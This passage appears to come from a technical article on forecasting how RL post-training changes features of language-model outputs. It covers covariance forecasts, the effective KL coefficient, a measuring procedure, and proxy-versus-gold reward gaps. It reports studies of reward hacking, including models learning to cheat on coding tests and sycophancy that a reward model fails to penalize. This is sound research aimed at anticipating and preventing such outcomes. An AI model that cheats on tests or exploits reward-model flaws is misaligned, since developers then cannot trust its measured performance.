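The initial rise was indeed nearly the same at every β. But reducing β to a quarter raised the final response by a factor of 1.9, not 4. The curves fit well if the effective KL coefficient is β + 0.0065, in which case quartering β would raise the final response by a factor of 1.8. The extra term might come from finite step sizes or clipping. Its size is uncertain, since a second experiment gave 0.0029 after a price rise and zero after a price cut.

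A developer who assumed κ = 1/β would have overestimated the changes in the main experiment about fourfold. β was 0.005, so 1/β was 200, but the fitted values of κ were 41 to 49. The shares calculated earlier for the optimal policy may also be too high for a real run with the same nominal β.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

All of these runs used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar forecast in the development of a language model with 501 billion parameters. For GRPO, it approximates the growth in a behavior's log-odds L as

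dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · p(1 − p),

where p is the share of responses with the behavior, g is its reward advantage in within-group standard deviations, and c is a constant that the developers fit on one completed run. They estimate the starting p and g from a few dozen groups of scored responses before training.

A related formula predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 post-training runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best results among repeated samples. This result is for reward components, so it is only indirect evidence about features. Reflection AI also reports that the equation predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards, and that it used these forecasts to reduce unnecessary Markdown and template-heavy answers.

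The factor p(1 − p) in this equation slows the growth of rare features. In the idealized updates, a given reward gap shifts the log-odds at the same speed however common the feature is. In Beam's equation, the same gap initially raises the log-odds of a behavior found in one response in 1,000 about 90 times more slowly than those of a behavior found in one in 10.

Timing also depends on the rest of the training setup. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models that learn to cheat on coding tests, and defined the onset as the first training step at which half of the attempts involve cheating. A policy that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner, and the same policy reached it at very different times when the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of attempts per prompt changed. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter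 model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new setups. The predicted median onset differed from the observed one by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each setup. These rewards came from automatic tests, but the result suggests that a few complete runs can provide the information about timing that a covariance lacks.

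Two other methods forecast more than the first-order change. *CriticHack* (2026) reweights a robot policy's initial attempts by their reward to predict which failures training will amplify, and its predictions held in all three arrangements of a stacking task. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines policies already trained on other rewards to approximate the policy that a new reward would produce. A coverage score indicates beforehand whether the existing policies can represent the new reward. The method generates text, so a developer could read the output and notice a feature that nobody had thought to measure. Hamidieh and colleagues tested how well the method reproduced the intended effects of training, but they did not test unintended effects.

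### A measuring procedure

Wang and colleagues give a recipe for comparing two reward models before training. With a check of the highest scores added, it also works for a single reward model:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, with the decoding settings that training will use. Rare features need more samples.
2. Score the responses and scale the scores as training will. For GRPO, divide them by their within-prompt standard deviation. To compare two reward models, use the difference between their scores.
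3. Compute the covariance between each feature and the score within each prompt, then average over prompts. Its sign is the forecast of direction.
4. Compare how often the feature appears in the highest-scoring response to each prompt with how often it appears overall.
5. Repeat step 3 with a separate measure of quality, such as a stronger judge, in place of the feature.
6. To forecast the size of a change, take κ from an earlier run of the same training pipeline instead of using 1/β.
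7. Track the KL divergence during training, and repeat the measurement on fresh samples at checkpoints.

Step 4 checks the highest-scoring responses because they can reverse the direction of change under strong optimization, as in the earlier case of unequal spread. This check requires more prompts than the covariance does because it uses only one response from each. In the running example, the feature appears in the highest-scoring of 16 responses 13.5% of the time, compared with 10% overall. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so detecting the difference reliably would take about a thousand prompts. Sixteen responses per prompt are also too few to determine what best-of-256 would select.

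### From a forecast change to distortion

The covariance predicts how a feature will change, whether or not the change is an improvement. Formatting and length increased under all three real upgrades, as forecast. With the strongest upgrade, gold reward also ended 0.27 standard deviations higher than with the original proxy, and unbacked reward ended 0.38 lower. Longer answers alone would therefore have been a poor reason to reject that reward model.

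In the earlier experiments, sycophancy showed the opposite combination, with a large offset and hardly any growth. A covariance near zero correctly predicts little change, but it would not show that the reward model had stopped penalizing a serious fault.

A developer can separate the two questions by computing a feature's covariance with both the proxy reward and the quality measure. If responses with the feature in the running example were truly 0.3 standard deviations better, its covariance would be 0.027 with quality and 0.045 with reward. The offset would account for the difference, which is 40% of the forecast growth at first order.

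Whether the proxy undervalues or overvalues real formatting depends on which elements count as formatting. When Wang and colleagues deleted only headers and bold text, gold reward fell by 0.31 standard deviations and proxy reward by 0.17, so the proxy undervalued those elements. When they deleted headers, bold text and list markers together, gold reward fell by 0.22 and proxy reward by 0.49, so the proxy overvalued formatting as a whole. This comparison cannot detect a bias that the gold models share with the proxy.
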